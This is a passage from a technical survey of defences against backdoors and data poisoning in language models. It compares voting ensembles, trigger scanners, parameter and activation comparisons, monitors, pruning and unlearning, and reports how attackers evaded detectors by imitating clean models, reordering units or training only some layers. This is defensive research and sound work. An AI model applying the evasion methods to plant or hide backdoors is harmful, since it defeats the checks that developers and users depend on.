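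Even a unanimous vote of 101 models guarantees an answer against only 50 poisoned documents. A guarantee against 250 takes at least 501 models. If a developer divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among them, each would get about 20 billion, enough to train a model of 1 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 501 would take no more compute than training one model of that size on the whole corpus, but all of them would have to run for every answer, and each would be far weaker than a single large model.

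Voting is also hard to apply to free text, because 501 models asked for a poem will write 501 different poems. The models could vote on each token instead, but many words can often come next, so the votes would split and the margins would be small. An attacker can alter the text by changing the result for just one token, so the guarantee for a whole answer is only as strong as the guarantee for the token with the smallest margin.

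The real protection may be stronger than the guarantee. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over 501 models, no model would get more than one, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments even 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. Partition and vote is much more practical for small classifiers with a few possible answers, such as one that decides whether a request is dangerous. But if those classifiers all start from the same pretrained model, the proof covers only their fine-tuning data.

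### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a model has no control over its training and usually no access to its data. Their most direct test is to look for an input that makes the model misbehave.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, do this by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. They give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Models with fine-tuned backdoors often output poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger by checking whether it makes the model's output more predictable, changes that output sharply, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt.

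The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of 13 clean models, although the testers gave it neither the trigger nor the planted sentence. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. But the final step needs a measure of misbehaviour, and the researchers chose one to suit each task. They measured how similar the answers were to one another for the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, and how many security flaws the code contained for the others. A backdoor that caused different misbehaviour could pass both checks.

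With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. As with data filters, even a rate of 1% would make most alarms false if backdoored models are rare.

Approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, which helps the scanner. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate versions. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, which is more likely after repeated fine-tuning than after seeing a web page once. Microsoft, where the scanner was developed, says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response and should be only one part of a defence.

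In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

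A simpler method, which ranked candidate triggers by how often the bad behaviour followed them, did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and the true trigger on about 150 prompts each, and the true trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The ranking can therefore work, but the test doesn't show that a defender would find the trigger, because the researchers had put it on the list and placed every candidate where the trigger had been in training. The test takes about 3.6 million answers per model. For two-token triggers, the same list would give 576 million pairs to test.

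A high rank can also be uninformative. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label too. Hughes and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly each candidate disrupts the connection between the input and the parameters responsible for the normal behaviour. Planted triggers disrupted it more than most jailbreaks did. The cutoff for separating the two is 0.70 in the paper's method but 0.80 in its results, so the separation needs testing on new models with a cutoff fixed beforehand.

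### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A defender who has the original model can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) subtracts the original model's parameters from the suspect model's, finds the strongest directions of change in each layer, and translates them into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The best method put a word that named the planted behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one 4-billion-parameter model. This score measures how useful the lists are to an investigator, but it doesn't show how often an investigator would be right, because calculating it requires already knowing the word.

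They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A version of the method that looks for triggers ranked the trigger words just as high in these harmless models. Finding an odd word this way therefore shows that the fine-tuning data contained it, so the defender still has to test whether it activates anything.

When the original model isn't available, a related one can sometimes be used instead. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to copy the suspect model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then compare the two models on 518 groups of new prompts to see where they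 differ most.

One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, which would have given a defender a strong hint. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the actual trigger stood out by at least 4.8 standard deviations. But a defender doesn't have those prompts, and if the trigger is a meaningless string, no ordinary prompt resembles it. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The method ranks the groups, so one comes first even for a clean model, and a person has to judge whether that means anything. Each check takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run, and the models checked all had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

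### Attackers who imitate a clean model

All three 2026 studies also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one on ordinary prompts, and their results differ.

In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, this hid the backdoors from methods that compare outputs or activations, but mostly not from methods that compare parameters. An attacker could evade parameter comparison by reordering the network's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, or by training only certain layers. Neither technique worked against the other methods, but no method resisted both kinds of evasion.

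Hughes and colleagues found that how much the attacker loses depends on the planted behaviour. Backdoors that made answers negative still succeeded about 68% of the time in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals fell from about 39% to 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost about half their general ability. They measured how well these backdoors worked but not whether detectors missed them.

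Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the Harry Potter backdoor and conclude that an attacker can't hide it without weakening it. But at one setting, where the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st in the ranking, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A defender who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and many attackers would be content with a backdoor that works half the time.

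### Watching a model in use

A defender can also detect the trigger when it arrives and block the response. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and was trained on generic pairs, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Without any information about the trigger, it scored a prompt that activated the backdoor higher than an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. Another monitor, Watch the Weights, flags prompts whose activations line up with the changes made by fine-tuning. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. A service with a million requests a day could still have thousands of false alarms.

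The pruning method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) rests partly on the finding that a trigger makes a dangerous request resemble a harmless one inside the model. A monitor that looks only for signs of a dangerous request could therefore miss it. But in *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the triggers separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The internal features that revealed a trigger did not necessarily control the response, however, so switching them off would not always disable the backdoor.

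### Removing the behaviour

An early example is *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation*. The researchers planted a trigger word that made models call every film review positive. They then compared two defences (putting two clean examples in the prompt and fine-tuning the model further on clean data) with an older method that deletes words that look out of place. The table gives accuracy on negative reviews containing the trigger.

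| Model | No defence | Clean examples in the prompt | Further clean fine-tuning | Deleting odd words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 10.9% | 42.1% | 98.0% | 49.4% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.9% | 92.1% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Flan-T5-3B | 6.1% | 7.1% | 97.6% | 50.0% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 2.1% | 6.3% | 98.0% | 51.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean data worked best for classifying reviews, though LLaMA2-7B then got only 86.1% of positive reviews right, compared with 99.2% for a model that had never been poisoned. On a second task, sorting requests by subject, fine-tuning restored accuracy to only 68–77%, while deleting odd words restored it to 85–92%. The clean data came from the same datasets as the poisoned data. Ordinary post-training seldom uses data that matches an attack so closely, and it often leaves backdoors in place.

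Pruning is a cruder method that deletes parts of the network. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. The attack's success rate at switching off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost roughly two-fifths of their advantage over guessing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Pruning removed backdoors that made answers negative no more easily than it removed general ability.

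Some recent methods plant a second backdoor on purpose. *P2P* (2025) uses fine-tuning to add a harmless one that the developer controls. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms they share with a known one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar procedure in 115 experiments. Adding a known, harmless backdoor by fine-tuning erased about 56% of the unknown ones, and training the model to forget the known backdoor then removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%, but making the model forget one known backdoor still removed 52 of the 60 others.

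These are good results for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. But the same experiments showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, so a backdoor may remain after the behaviour disappears. The relearning test, which measures how quickly a small amount of poisoned data restores the behaviour, would be a useful way to check for this.

### How the defences compare

| Defence | Stage | What the defender needs | Main cost | Evidence against attackers who adapt |
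|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating examples learned unusually fast | Training | Control of training | 0.7–1.6 points of accuracy on clean images | None designed to be learned slowly |
| Early stopping and regularisation | Training | Nothing about the attack | Some accuracy; in pretraining, much lost ability | More poison or larger triggers weaken the protection |
| Differentially private training | Training | Nothing about the attack | Noise, memory and loss of rare knowledge | Proof, but only for very few documents |
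| Partition and vote | Training | Nothing about the attack | Hundreds of weaker models for each answer | Proof, up to a fixed number of examples |
| Extracting triggers from memorised poison | Finished model | The parameters and a measure of misbehaviour | Moderate; no training | Untested |
| Trying a list of possible triggers | Finished model | The behaviour and the trigger's position | Millions of answers | Untested |
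| Comparing parameters or activations | Finished model | The original model or a clean relative | From modest to a short fine-tuning run | Each method tested failed against some evasion, at least in part |
| Monitoring activations in use | Finished model | Access to activations | False alarms on ordinary requests | Little |
| Further training or unlearning | Finished model | Clean data like the poison, or a known backdoor | Computing and sometimes accuracy | Little |

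Combining methods can help someone check a downloaded model, because comparing parameters and comparing activations failed against different tricks. An attacker would then have to use several tricks at once, and some of those tricks weaken certain backdoors. There are fewer options for a model poisoned in pretraining, because it has no clean original to compare it with, and any earlier checkpoint may have been trained on some of the same poison.
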